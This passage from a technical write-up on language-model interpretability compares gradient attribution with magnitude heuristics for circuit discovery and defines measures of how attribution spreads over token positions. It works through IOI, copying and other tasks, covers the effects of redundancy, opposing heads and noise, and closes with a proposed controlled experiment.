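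|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | About 424,000 | Similar faithfulness with "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges" |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | About 593,000 | High faithfulness at much smaller sizes |
| IOI, Llama-3-8B | About 26 million | High faithfulness at much smaller sizes |
| Winobias, Llama-3-8B | About 34 million | High faithfulness at much smaller sizes |

The results appear as curves, without a table of exact circuit sizes, so it's hard to tell which task gained most. The Winobias prompts were ones that Llama gets wrong by following a stereotype, such as deciding that "she" refers to the nurse when it refers to the doctor. Oddly, small circuits often gave the right answer, and the bias returned only as the circuits grew. This effect was stronger when positions were treated separately.

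Part of the gain from separating positions comes from how connections are counted. A position-blind circuit includes each of its connections at every position, so a connection that matters at only one of 12 positions is counted 12 times, compared with once in a position-aware circuit. The saving is largest when each connection matters at few positions, so a large gain is evidence that individual connections are concentrated. The circuit as a whole can still have a high spread if different connections are concentrated at different positions.

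Better rankings probably account for some of the gain too. For IOI in GPT-2 small, allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 13.4% of the top 5% of connections and 12.1% of the top 10%. Repeating one method on different subsets of the data changed only 2.4% and 2.3%, respectively. So the cancellation that Haklay and colleagues found in the top 1% extends well down the ranking. We can't tell from this how much cancellation reduces faithfulness, because the position-aware method also differs in having crossing connections.

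Both methods used gradients, so gradient use can't explain the difference between them. The comparison doesn't show whether a magnitude heuristic would gain as much from treating positions separately.

### From scores to one number

Let $s_{c,t}$ be the score of component *c* at position *t*, obtained from either gradient attribution or exact patching. The share of the total absolute score at position *t* is

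$$p_t = \frac{\sum_c |s_{c,t}|}{\sum_{t'} \sum_c |s_{c,t'}|}$$

The shares add up to 1, and there are several standard ways to summarize how evenly they are divided. The simplest is the largest share. The participation ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The effective number of positions is the exponential of the entropy:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_t p_t^2} \qquad\qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t\right)$$

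Suppose four positions have shares of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The squares are 0.49, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.525, so the participation ratio is 1/0.525, or about 1.9. The entropy is 0.914, so the effective number is about 2.5.

| Shares | Largest share | Participation ratio | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at one position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
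| Four equal shares | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.70, and 0.01 at each of 30 others | 0.70 | 2.0 | 5.1 |

The participation ratio and the effective number agree when the shares are equal but differ when there is a long tail of small ones. In the last row, the tail hardly affects the participation ratio but doubles the effective number compared with the second row. The participation ratio is the better measure if those 30 small shares are noise, but it hides nearly a third of the effect if they are real. Noise seems the more likely problem in long prompts, so the participation ratio is probably the safer default.

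None of these measures takes account of sign. A fourth measure does, by comparing the total score with and without cancellation across positions:

$$R = \frac{\sum_c \left| \sum_t s_{c,t} \right|}{\sum_c \sum_t |s_{c,t}|}$$

*R* is the share of the absolute score that remains after summing each component's signed scores across positions. It equals 1 if no component's score changes sign between positions, whether the circuit uses one position or fifty. *R* therefore measures cancellation rather than spread, but a low value is a reason for caution about the other three measures.

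The earlier example with components A to D shows why. The absolute scores add up to 6.4, and adding the scores with their signs leaves 3.4, so *R* is 0.53. Including component D raises the participation ratio from 2.4 to 2.8, which makes the circuit look more spread out even though D adds nothing to the whole.

A researcher can also calculate shares for one component at a time. In IOI each head acts mainly at one position, so each head has a participation ratio close to 1 even though the circuit covers three positions. A rule that uses only the last position fails when the whole circuit is widely spread. Summing scores over positions causes cancellation only when individual components act at several positions.

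Ablations of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small give a rough estimate of its spread on a real task. Disabling the previous-token heads at "went" lowered the circuit's logit difference by 1.79. The losses for the two groups of heads at the second "John" add up to 4.63, and those for the S-inhibition and name-mover heads at "to" add up to 3.85. The shares are therefore 17%, 45% and 37%, which give a participation ratio of 2.7 and an effective number of 2.8, so the effect is divided almost evenly over the three positions. The true share at "to" may be higher because of the backup heads, and the calculation leaves out the MLP blocks.

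### A measurement on a copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured attribution by position on a task where the model has to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The correct continuation is the sixth word. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the repeated five.

The researchers had already found circuits for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they used four sets of words grouped by frequency and a mixed control set, and drew three samples from each set, for a total of 75 runs. They then recomputed the gradient scores for every run with EAP-IG, keeping a separate score for each connection at each position.

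The last position, where the model makes its prediction, had 64% to 74% of the absolute score, depending on the model. The rest was at the other four repeated words, with less towards the first of them. When signed scores were added up, cancellation removed 7% to 13% of the absolute total. This loss isn't directly comparable with Haklay and colleagues' figures for IOI, which are counts of the connections that enter or leave the top of a ranking. A small loss of total score could still move many connections across a cut-off.

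These shares limit the participation ratio to between 1.6 and 2.3 and the effective number to between 1.8 and 3.2, however the remaining 26% to 36% is divided among the other four positions. The copying circuit appears fairly concentrated, with a lower participation ratio than the rough figure for IOI.

The profiles were also consistent. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections shared by two circuits and compared how their scores were distributed over the five positions. The average cosine similarity (1 means identical profiles) was 0.981 to 0.995 between samples from the same set of words, and 0.978 to 0.990 between different sets. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and is equivalent to moving one or two percentage points of the score to other positions. So measures of spread can be stable enough to detect small changes, at least when the task and the form of the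 prompt stay the same.

A stable measurement can still miss positions that the circuit uses. The score was exactly zero at every position before the repeated words, because the two prompts are identical there. In the usual explanation of copying, a previous-token head stores information about the preceding word at one of those positions, the sixth word, much as in the IOI circuit. The measurement gives that step no share, however important it is. It shows how the contrastive signal is divided among five positions, and the circuit almost certainly uses at least one more.

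### Spread over positions and spread over components

One can apply the same formulas to components by summing each component's scores over positions and calculating its share of the total. The results for components and positions can be very different. For example, the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b came to use fewer neurons but more positions during training.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar et al., 2025) uses an entropy-based measure of this kind, the Index of Distributed Computation, which runs from 0 to 1. The index is calculated from Shapley values, which average a neuron's contribution over many combinations of intact and disabled neurons, so it doesn't depend on gradients. In small networks trained to read handwritten digits, recognizing a 9 had the highest index and recognizing a 1 the lowest. Regularization, which penalizes large weights during training, lowered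 the index. Disabling the 40 most important of 200 neurons reduced accuracy to chance in the regularized networks but only to 50% in the others. These networks don't process a sequence of tokens, so the index measures spread over components, not over token positions.

A circuit in a language model can apparently be spread over many layers while its result becomes visible at only a few tokens. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Gradient attribution, activation patching and linear probes all pointed to layers 17 to 35, about half of the model. Attention layers 24 and 21 and the MLP blocks in layers 35 and 31 had the largest effects.

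Rios-Sialer and colleagues then looked at four tokens that mark the change from the user's turn to the model's. The activations for the two choices overlapped heavily at the first token and were clearly separate by the fourth. This looks like a circuit with high spread over components and low spread over positions. Patching supports the claim about layers, but the claim about positions comes from plotting the activations, and activations can separate at a position that has little effect on the answer. To establish low spread over positions, they would have to patch the four tokens and a sample of others one at a time.

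A common alternative to these formulas is to count the components needed to reach a fixed share of the total attribution. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* does this for learned features at the input to block 8 of GPT-2 small. It compares a standard version of the model with a robust version, which was trained further on inputs altered to raise its error. The last column below gives the number of connections needed for a circuit with 95% faithfulness.

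| Task and model | Active features | Features for 80% of attribution | Connections for 95% faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, standard | 1,612 | 193 | 16,000 |
| IOI, robust | 1,196 | 163 | 2,000 |
| Greater-than, standard | 563 | 54 | 8,000 |
| Greater-than, robust | 360 | 33 | 2,000 |

IOI needs 3.6 times as many features as greater-than in the standard model, but the two are much closer as a proportion of the active features, at 12% and 10%. How they compare in their spread over components therefore depends on whether one uses counts or proportions.

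Attribution is also a poor guide to circuit size. In the robust model, IOI needs five times as many features as greater-than, but both need 2,000 connections. The paper tested only a limited set of circuit sizes, so the true numbers may differ somewhat. On IOI, the robust model needs only 16% fewer features than the standard model to account for 80% of the attribution, but an eighth as many connections to reach 95% faithfulness. At 70% faithfulness, however, the robust model needs about twice as many connections as the standard model.

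None of these counts measures spread over positions. The paper sums each feature's signed scores over the chosen positions before counting, so the counts don't distinguish a feature that acts at one name from one that acts at all three. Testing the hypothesis requires reporting both kinds of spread, because IOI may well be high on both, and either could then explain an advantage for gradients.

### Why gradient scores are not enough

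All the position-by-position scores from PEAP and the copying task come from gradients, so they are problematic evidence for a claim about when gradients help. Suppose a saturated attention head makes the gradient score at an important early position too low. The measured spread would then also be too low, and gradient attribution would miss the components at that position. The task would appear to support the hypothesis that gradients have little advantage when spread is low, even though its true spread is high and gradient attribution did poorly because of the saturation.

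Bayat Makou and colleagues measured positions with EAP-IG scores, and they also built circuits by keeping the connections with the highest scores. In Pythia-1.4b, these circuits had an accuracy of 0.02, compared with 0.88 for circuits of the same size found by ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections one at a time and checks each removal by patching. The scores may be better than this result suggests, because picking connections independently can leave gaps in the path from input to output, and a circuit with gaps fails even if every score is accurate. But a profile of positions based on these scores still needs an independent check.

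Haklay and colleagues' masks raise a milder version of the same concern, because gradients determine which tokens get their own span. Haklay and colleagues also tried choosing the important tokens by patching each token's embedding and got similar schemas, so the division into spans is unlikely to depend much on the gradient.

Exact patching is the obvious check. A researcher can patch all the circuit's components at one position together, which takes one run per position for each pair of prompts, or 14 runs for the usual IOI sentence. Patching each of the 144 heads at each position separately takes 2,016 runs, which is still practical for a few hundred pairs in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The two calculations measure slightly different things. Patching a whole position has the advantage of counting a signal only once, even if it passes through ten components in turn at that position.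 Patching those components separately would count it ten times.

Patching whole positions still leaves some double counting. Because each step of the IOI circuit depends on the one before it, the losses from disabling the five groups of heads add up to 3.3 times the circuit's logit difference. The total would be about 1 times the logit difference if the groups contributed independently, and lower if they were substitutes for each other. Participation ratios can't distinguish these cases. For example, a chain of three positions scores 3, and so do three positions that each supply a third of the answer. Reporting the sum of the losses alongside the participation ratio would distinguish them.

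Patching one position at a time may show no effect anywhere when positions can substitute for one another, or when there is little effect to recover, as in the TabPFN study with 64 samples. The shares would then be ratios of very small numbers, and a participation ratio calculated from them would mean almost nothing.

Shapley values, which Dixit and colleagues use for neurons, would handle chains and substitutes better. The researcher would treat each span as a unit, patch every combination of spans, and average what each span adds. With the nine spans in the IOI schema, this takes 2⁹ = 512 runs per pair of prompts. With 14 separate tokens it takes 16,384, so grouping tokens into spans makes the calculation feasible. The calculation uses no gradients, though they may play a small role in choosing the spans.

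### Corrupted prompts, token groups and prompt length

Even perfectly accurate scores depend on how the researcher sets up the comparison. The corrupted prompt sets an upper limit on the measured spread, because positions before the first changed token always have a share of zero. The limits for some of the tasks discussed so far are very different:

| Task | What changes | Tokens in the prompt | Positions that can have a share |
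|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | All three names | 14 | 13 |
| IOI | The second "John" | 14 | 5 |
| Greater-than | Last two digits of the start year | 12 | 5 |
| Copying | The five repeated words | 21 | 5 |
| Agreement ("The guard near the doctors") | The subject | 5 | 4 |

Haklay and colleagues used three new names for IOI and changed only the last two digits of the year for greater-than. A participation ratio calculated from those scores could be higher for IOI simply because more positions are available. If only the second "John" is changed, the ratio can be at most 5 for both tasks.

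A partial remedy is to corrupt the prompt in several ways and combine the results. For Winobias, Haklay and colleagues replaced activations with averages over 16 examples covering all four types of prompt, because they expected any single type of corrupted prompt to isolate only part of the circuit. With averages, a position can have an effect even where no particular pair of prompts would differ. But averages can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the task, which might add small shares at many positions.

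The measured spread also depends on how a researcher groups tokens. If absolute scores are added up, joining positions can only lower the spread. In the worked example, combining the three smaller shares into one span gives shares of 0.70 and 0.30, and lowers the participation ratio from 1.9 to 1.7 and the effective number from 2.5 to 1.8. PEAP adds signed scores within a span, so opposite effects cancel before the shares are calculated, which could raise or lower the participation ratio.

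There is no agreed way to choose the spans. For the greater-than task, the schema that Claude wrote without a mask put all four digits of the start year into one span. The hand-written schema and the one written with a mask separated the first two digits from the last two, which are the ones that change. The schema with one span for the whole year gave lower faithfulness in small circuits but higher faithfulness in larger ones, so comparing faithfulness doesn't clearly show which schema is better.

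Small errors can accumulate at more positions in longer prompts, which raises the effective number in particular. Dividing the entropy by its largest possible value gives a measure between 0 and 1, but this measure falls when tokens that do nothing are added to the prompt. The worked example scores 0.66 in a prompt with four tokens and 0.35 in a prompt with 14, although the circuit is the same. A similar effect may explain why Dixit and colleagues' index fell as they added neurons to their networks, with or without regularization. Leaving the participation ratio undivided and using prompts of equal length avoids both problems.

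### The last position

A language model computes its answer from the vector at the last position, so nearly every circuit has some of its effect there. This makes tasks look more alike than they are. If an early position holds all the relevant information and a head carries it to the end, the participation ratio will likely be around 2. If the information comes from three early positions but most of the measured effect is at the end, the ratio could easily be below 2. The high share at the last position in the copying task may partly reflect the many components that act there once the model has found the word.

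One solution is to report the last position's share separately and calculate the participation ratio over the other positions. This can change which task is more spread out. Without the last position, the rough figure for IOI falls from 2.7 to 1.7, because the second "John" accounts for most of what remains. For agreement in Pythia-1b, the effects of what L13 H7 reads from the subject, the preposition and the following noun give a participation ratio of 1.9. Agreement would then be slightly more spread out than IOI, which is the reverse of the usual view.

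That comparison isn't fair, because the IOI figure comes from disabling groups of heads, and the agreement figure comes from patching what a single head reads, in a different model. But it does show that there is only a weak basis for calling IOI the high-spread task and agreement the low-spread task. Which task ranks higher could depend on how a study treats the last position, a choice most studies never mention.

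The shortest agreement prompt, "The guard", fixes the low end of the scale, because its changed token is also its last and the participation ratio is therefore exactly 1 with any scoring method. No similar prompt exists for the high end. A researcher would have to build a task in which several positions each supply part of the answer, then confirm by patching that the model uses all of them.

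## Other explanations for differences between tasks

IOI and verb agreement differ in more than the number of positions involved. The IOI circuit has backup heads, heads that lower the correct answer's score, and a longer chain of steps. IOI prompt pairs also often differ by more words. Any of these differences could make one selection rule look better than another on IOI.

In the IOI circuit, the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers all act at the final token, which helps to separate the explanations. If redundancy or opposition causes a gap between gradient attribution and the magnitude heuristic, it should appear even when both rules use only the last position. But if spread across positions causes the gap, it should depend on what happens at earlier positions.

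### Redundancy

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example of how redundancy hides a component. A head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but disabling it lowers the logit difference by only 0.2 because other components make up the other 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which other components compensated for about 70% of the effect, so the main component still had a visible effect.

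In IOI, the compensation is larger. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, disabled all three name movers in GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

They then tested whether different scores could find the eight backups among the 141 heads that aren't name movers. The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup, so 0.5 is chance.

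| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Disabling one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Plain gradient times activation | 0.650 |
| GradDrop, from AtP\* | 0.665 |
| Change in the plain gradient score after disabling the name movers | 0.911 |
| Correlation of the head's output size with that of the name movers | 0.93 |
| Growth in the head's effect after disabling the name movers | 0.941 |

The gradient scores are poor until the researchers disable the name movers and the backups start to matter. The correlation score is more surprising because it finds the backups in the intact model without a gradient. It measures whether two outputs vary together, not how much either one changes, so it isn't a magnitude heuristic. The gradient scores also didn't use contrastive pairs; they multiplied the gradient by the head's whole activation. But the result suggests that activations contain information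 about backups that gradients don't.

Whether each selection rule picks out a backup depends on why the backup is inactive. If it already writes the name but the extra signal has little effect on later components, its activation changes between the prompts and its gradient is close to zero, so the magnitude heuristic selects it and gradient attribution doesn't. If it writes very little until the name movers fail, both rules will probably miss it. The tripling of the backups' direct contribution suggests that much of their inactivity in GPT-2 small is of this second kind.

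If a circuit contains the name movers, leaving out the backup name movers hardly affects its faithfulness. A rule that selects all eight backups takes up places that other heads could fill more usefully, which hurts most in small circuits. But a rule that misses the name movers and finds the backups can still produce a fairly faithful circuit, because the backups take over. Redundancy could therefore widen the gap between the two rules on IOI or hide it.

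A test of completeness would be stricter than one of faithfulness. Gong and colleagues compared how much the full model and a circuit each lose when the name movers are disabled. The two losses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without the backups, and by 0.24 once the eight heads whose effects grew most were added. A magnitude heuristic that happened to select backups could therefore beat gradient attribution on a completeness test, even if it did worse on faithfulness.

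### Depth, reversal and sorting

Depth could also explain differences between tasks, because a gradient has to pass through every later layer. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven integers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Each model had four layers with four heads and one MLP block per layer, which gives 20 components to rank.

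The gradient ranking ordered components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to each component's weights. The causal ranking ordered them by the drop in accuracy after replacing each component's output with its average. On reversal, the two rankings had a mean correlation of 0.72 over nine training runs. On sorting, the mean was 0.27 over ten runs, and individual runs ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. The difference between the tasks is more than five times its standard error, so the choice of runs is unlikely to explain it.

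On sorting, ranking by gradient tended to place heads in the second layer too high and heads in the last layer too low. Over the ten runs, 21 of the 40 heads in the second layer ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by causal effect, and 17 of the 40 in the last layer ranked at least six places lower. Gradients were also about three times larger in the second layer than in the last, regardless of what the heads were doing. Ye found a weaker form of the same pattern on reversal.

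Redundancy may explain part of the pattern. On sorting, disabling one overvalued component lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while disabling the overvalued components together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average single loss instead of the sum of the single losses. Disabling only the two most overvalued components gives a fairer estimate. It reduced accuracy by 25.4 points, about four times the 6.2 expected from two separate losses.

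This also raises doubts about which ranking was wrong. On sorting, disabling the two most undervalued components caused a drop of 13.9 points, compared with 25.4 for the two most overvalued, though the results varied a lot between runs. The early heads may have mattered, as the gradient ranking indicated, and disabling them one at a time may have hidden their importance. On reversal, the undervalued pair clearly mattered more (36.4 points against 10.1).

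The study is only indirect evidence about the spread hypothesis. Ye used a weight gradient, which involves no contrastive pair or activation difference, so the study didn't test gradient attribution as defined here. It also didn't compare the gradient with a magnitude heuristic. Still, the result fits the hypothesis poorly. To reverse a list, the model copies each output from one input position, whereas to sort a list it must compare many positions. Sorting therefore probably has higher spread, yet the gradient did worse on it. A magnitude heuristic might have done even worse, but nobody has tested this.

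If depth were the main cause of differences between tasks, gradient attribution should be less accurate on circuits with more steps, and its advantage on IOI should shrink. The effect would be clearest in a deep circuit with low spread.

### Opposing components

Because the magnitude heuristic ignores signs, it can select heads that oppose the answer. Suppose five heads at the last position contribute 3, 2, 1, −2.5 and −1.5 to the logit difference, and their activation differences are proportional to the sizes of these contributions. The full model's logit difference is 2. For a three-head circuit, the magnitude heuristic selects the heads contributing 3, −2.5 and 2, which give a total of 2.5 and a faithfulness of 1.25. Signed gradient scores select those contributing 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 6 and a faithfulness of 3.

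On a measure that rewards high faithfulness, such as CPR, gradient attribution does much better than the magnitude heuristic, even though the example has only one position. If the aim is to match the full model, the magnitude heuristic does better, because its circuit's faithfulness is only 0.25 away from 1. Negative name movers alone could therefore produce a gap between the two methods on IOI, and the direction of the gap would depend on the measure. Ranking gradient scores by absolute value would remove the gap in this example.

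*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how much the sign of a score matters in practice. The researchers kept EAP-IG scores and changed only how they selected connections. They measured the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1. For this measure, MIB normally ranks connections by absolute score. The researchers found that this selects too many connections with negative scores, so they reserved a share of places for those with the highest positive scores.

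On IOI in GPT-2 small, this reduced the distance from 0.041 to 0.022. It also helped slightly in Qwen, but made the result worse in Gemma. It helped in three of the six combinations of task and model, even though the researchers had chosen the share separately for each. So sign can matter as much as one would expect from the negative name movers, but not on IOI in every model.

Opposition and redundancy are also hard to separate. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) report that the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair that follows when the name movers are disabled. These heads suppress the name that the name movers promote, so they suppress it less when the name movers are disabled.

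Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is generally of this kind. They vary the strength λ of the signal in an important component, from 1 (the original prompt) through 0 (no difference between the prompts) to −1 (the opposite prompt). In this range, a later component's contribution is close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

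A component with negative γ contributes more as the signal weakens, which looks like repair. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven had negative slopes.

A head with a negative slope can still help in the intact model. If its own contribution is 1 and γ is −0.5, it contributes 0.5 normally and 1 when the signal is gone. If γ is −1, it contributes nothing in the intact model, so an accurate gradient score would be zero and the head would look irrelevant. If γ is −2, it contributes −1, and a signed gradient ranking puts it near the bottom. The magnitude heuristic could rank the head equally highly in all three cases. A single kind of component could therefore produce what look like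 separate effects of redundancy and opposition.

Tasks may also differ in the amount of irrelevant activity. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses the gradient to screen out this activity. Changing three names in an IOI prompt probably causes more of it than making one noun plural. A magnitude heuristic could then do worse on IOI because the original and changed prompts differ more, regardless of how distributed the circuit is.

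### Noise and ties

Some differences between selection rules may be unrelated to the circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and for plain gradient attribution it often exceeded the mean.

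Averaging over prompts reduces the error in connections' scores, but perhaps not enough to rank connections with similar scores. If the standard deviation of a connection's scores equals their mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. Two connections with independent errors then need average scores about 28% apart before a researcher can order them with 95% confidence. Many connections near a circuit's cut-off probably have scores closer than that. Nikankin and colleagues found that 9.1% of connections on IOI in GPT-2 small had positive scores in some samples and negative in others.

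Méloux and colleagues also selected circuits from 100 bootstrap samples, which are datasets of the original size drawn from it at random with replacement. They measured overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number found in at least one of the two circuits. The index averaged 0.56 over their tasks and models. At that value, two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections.

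Changing the gradient method can have a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one variant's IOI circuit overlapped with the study's median circuit by only 0.07. But the circuits in this comparison had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the low overlap is weak evidence about methods that find working circuits.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) provides a better comparison, using six tasks and five models. For the same task, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks found by EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56, mostly because they shared MLP blocks. A low overlap between gradient and magnitude circuits would therefore not be evidence that magnitude is special. Disabling a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points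 more than disabling another task's circuit. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, a selection rule can do well by finding components that the model needs for almost everything.

Ties between scores can also create agreement. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two transformers trained to predict steps in short logical proofs, one of them with 75% of its weights set to zero. They ranked each model's 1,024 heads by the number of connections selected in them and compared the top ten. The average overlap was 0.67 on prompts that both models answered correctly. Many heads had the same score, and the program broke ties by list order, which favoured the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03.

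Gradient scores and activation differences rarely tie, because they aren't counts. In a separate analysis with continuous scores, Sheng and Fu found no ties at the cut-off. Components at positions before the first changed token do tie, because gradient attribution and the magnitude heuristic both score them zero. If a circuit lists components separately by position and has more places than there are nonzero scores, the rest will be filled in list order. The two methods would then agree on those places only because they use the same order.

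### How large a gap has to be

None of these studies sets a minimum for a meaningful gap between two rules. Nikankin and colleagues' results roughly show how much scores can vary under the same rule. Their baseline had a CPR of 2.93 for IOI in GPT-2 small on the validation set and 2.49 on the test set, a difference of 0.44. For the other five combinations of task and model, the difference was between 0.01 and 0.18. A gap of one or two tenths on a single set of prompts is therefore weak evidence of a meaningful difference between rules. The increases on verb agreement when other words separate the subject from the verb are of that size.

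Bootstrapping can improve the estimate of the difference in faithfulness between the two rules' circuits. The researcher resamples the prompts, computes both rules' scores on each sample, selects both circuits again and records the difference in faithfulness on held-out prompts. If the middle 95% of those differences excludes zero, the gap is larger than the noise from choosing prompts. Using the same samples for both rules keeps an unusually easy sample from raising only one rule's scores.

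Nikankin and colleagues instead selected edges by bootstrapping. They scored each edge on ten samples and kept only those whose average score was reliably positive or negative. On the validation sets, this raised CPR by 0.01 to 0.36 in all six combinations and moved faithfulness further from 1 in four of them. On the test sets, where they combined bootstrapping with a method for choosing the best connected set of edges, CPR rose in four cases and fell in two.

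Their filter is probably too lenient. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the standard error of the average score, but they divide it by the square root of the number of samples. With ten samples, this makes the confidence interval about three times too narrow. More bootstrap samples would narrow it further, even with no new prompts.

Bootstrapping also can't correct a systematic error. If a saturated attention head makes a gradient score too low, it will do so in every sample. And resampling prompts doesn't show how much the result would vary between separately trained models. That variation was considerable in Ye's study.

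Testing the hypothesis requires measuring the difference between two gaps, which is noisier than either gap. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 0.05, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of 0.10 and must be at least about 0.20 to be distinguishable from noise.

### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal, not a reported study. It places the same total contrast at one, two or four positions and keeps other features as similar as possible.

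A small transformer reads eight numbers and a question token, then answers "high" or "low". Four of the numbers count towards the answer, and the other four come from a separate set of tokens that the model should ignore. Training labels are random, with the log-odds of "high" equal to the sum of the four relevant numbers. The ideal logit difference therefore equals that sum.

| Contrast at | Relevant numbers, clean | Relevant numbers, corrupted | Ideal effect of patching each changed number |
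|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 2, 0, 0, 0 | −2, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Two positions | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −1, −1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Four positions | ½, ½, ½, ½ | −½, −½, −½, −½ | 1 |

The total changes from 2 to −2 in every row. All prompts have nine tokens, and the nonzero numbers should appear equally often in each possible position. Each pair also changes the same number of irrelevant tokens. Repeating one cue four times wouldn't work, because any single copy could then be enough, and redundancy would rise with spread.

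All three conditions use the same trained model, so its depth and backup heads stay the same. The model could still use different neurons for 2 and ½, so the researcher needs to check redundancy directly, which can be done by patching the changed positions separately and then together. If the separate effects add up to the joint effect in every condition, redundancy between positions hasn't changed. A similar check on groups of heads would detect backup heads.

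The experiment would compare the four basic rules, which apply either gradient attribution or the magnitude heuristic, at all positions or at the last token only. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) already provides a last-token magnitude heuristic. It computes each neuron's average activation on each of two contrasting sets of prompts and keeps the 0.1% of neurons with the largest absolute difference between the two averages. The gradient rules should use integrated gradients, and the researcher should rank components by both their signed and absolute scores. The direction-based rule from *Circuit Fingerprints* would be a useful fifth.

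The rules should rank heads and neurons, not whole MLP blocks. With four layers, four heads per layer and 512 neurons per MLP block, patching every head and neuron exactly at every position takes about 18,600 runs per pair of prompts, which is practical for a model this small. The results would be the reference for each ranking and would also provide a measure of the spread that doesn't use gradients.

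Let *F*(*n*) be the faithfulness of a rule's circuits, averaged over circuit sizes, when the contrast is at *n* positions. The main outcome is the interaction between rule and spread:

$$I = \left[F_{\text{grad}}(4) - F_{\text{mag}}(4)\right] - \left[F_{\text{grad}}(1) - F_{\text{mag}}(1)\right]$$

Both rules in this formula cover all positions. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Predicted result |
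|---|---|
| Spread | *I* is positive, and the gap at two positions is in between |
| Fixed position | *I* is near zero, and last-token rules do worse at every level of spread |
| Opposing components | The gap is similar at every level of spread and disappears with absolute gradient scores |
| Redundancy | The gap depends on how far separate patching effects differ from joint ones, not on the number of positions |
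| Noise | *I* changes sign between sets of prompts or trained models |

The researcher could test depth by training models with more layers on the same task and using patching to check that their circuits use more steps. Ye's correlations varied so much between runs that at least ten training runs per depth seem advisable.

A null result in the small model might occur only because the model responds equally to all four relevant numbers, which would leave the gradient with little to correct. Language models may treat positions less evenly, so the researcher should repeat the comparison in a pretrained model, perhaps with reviews of equal length in which one, two or four adjectives determine whether the final verdict is good or bad. Those adjectives won't contribute equally, so the analysis should use the spread measured by patching instead of the number of words changed.
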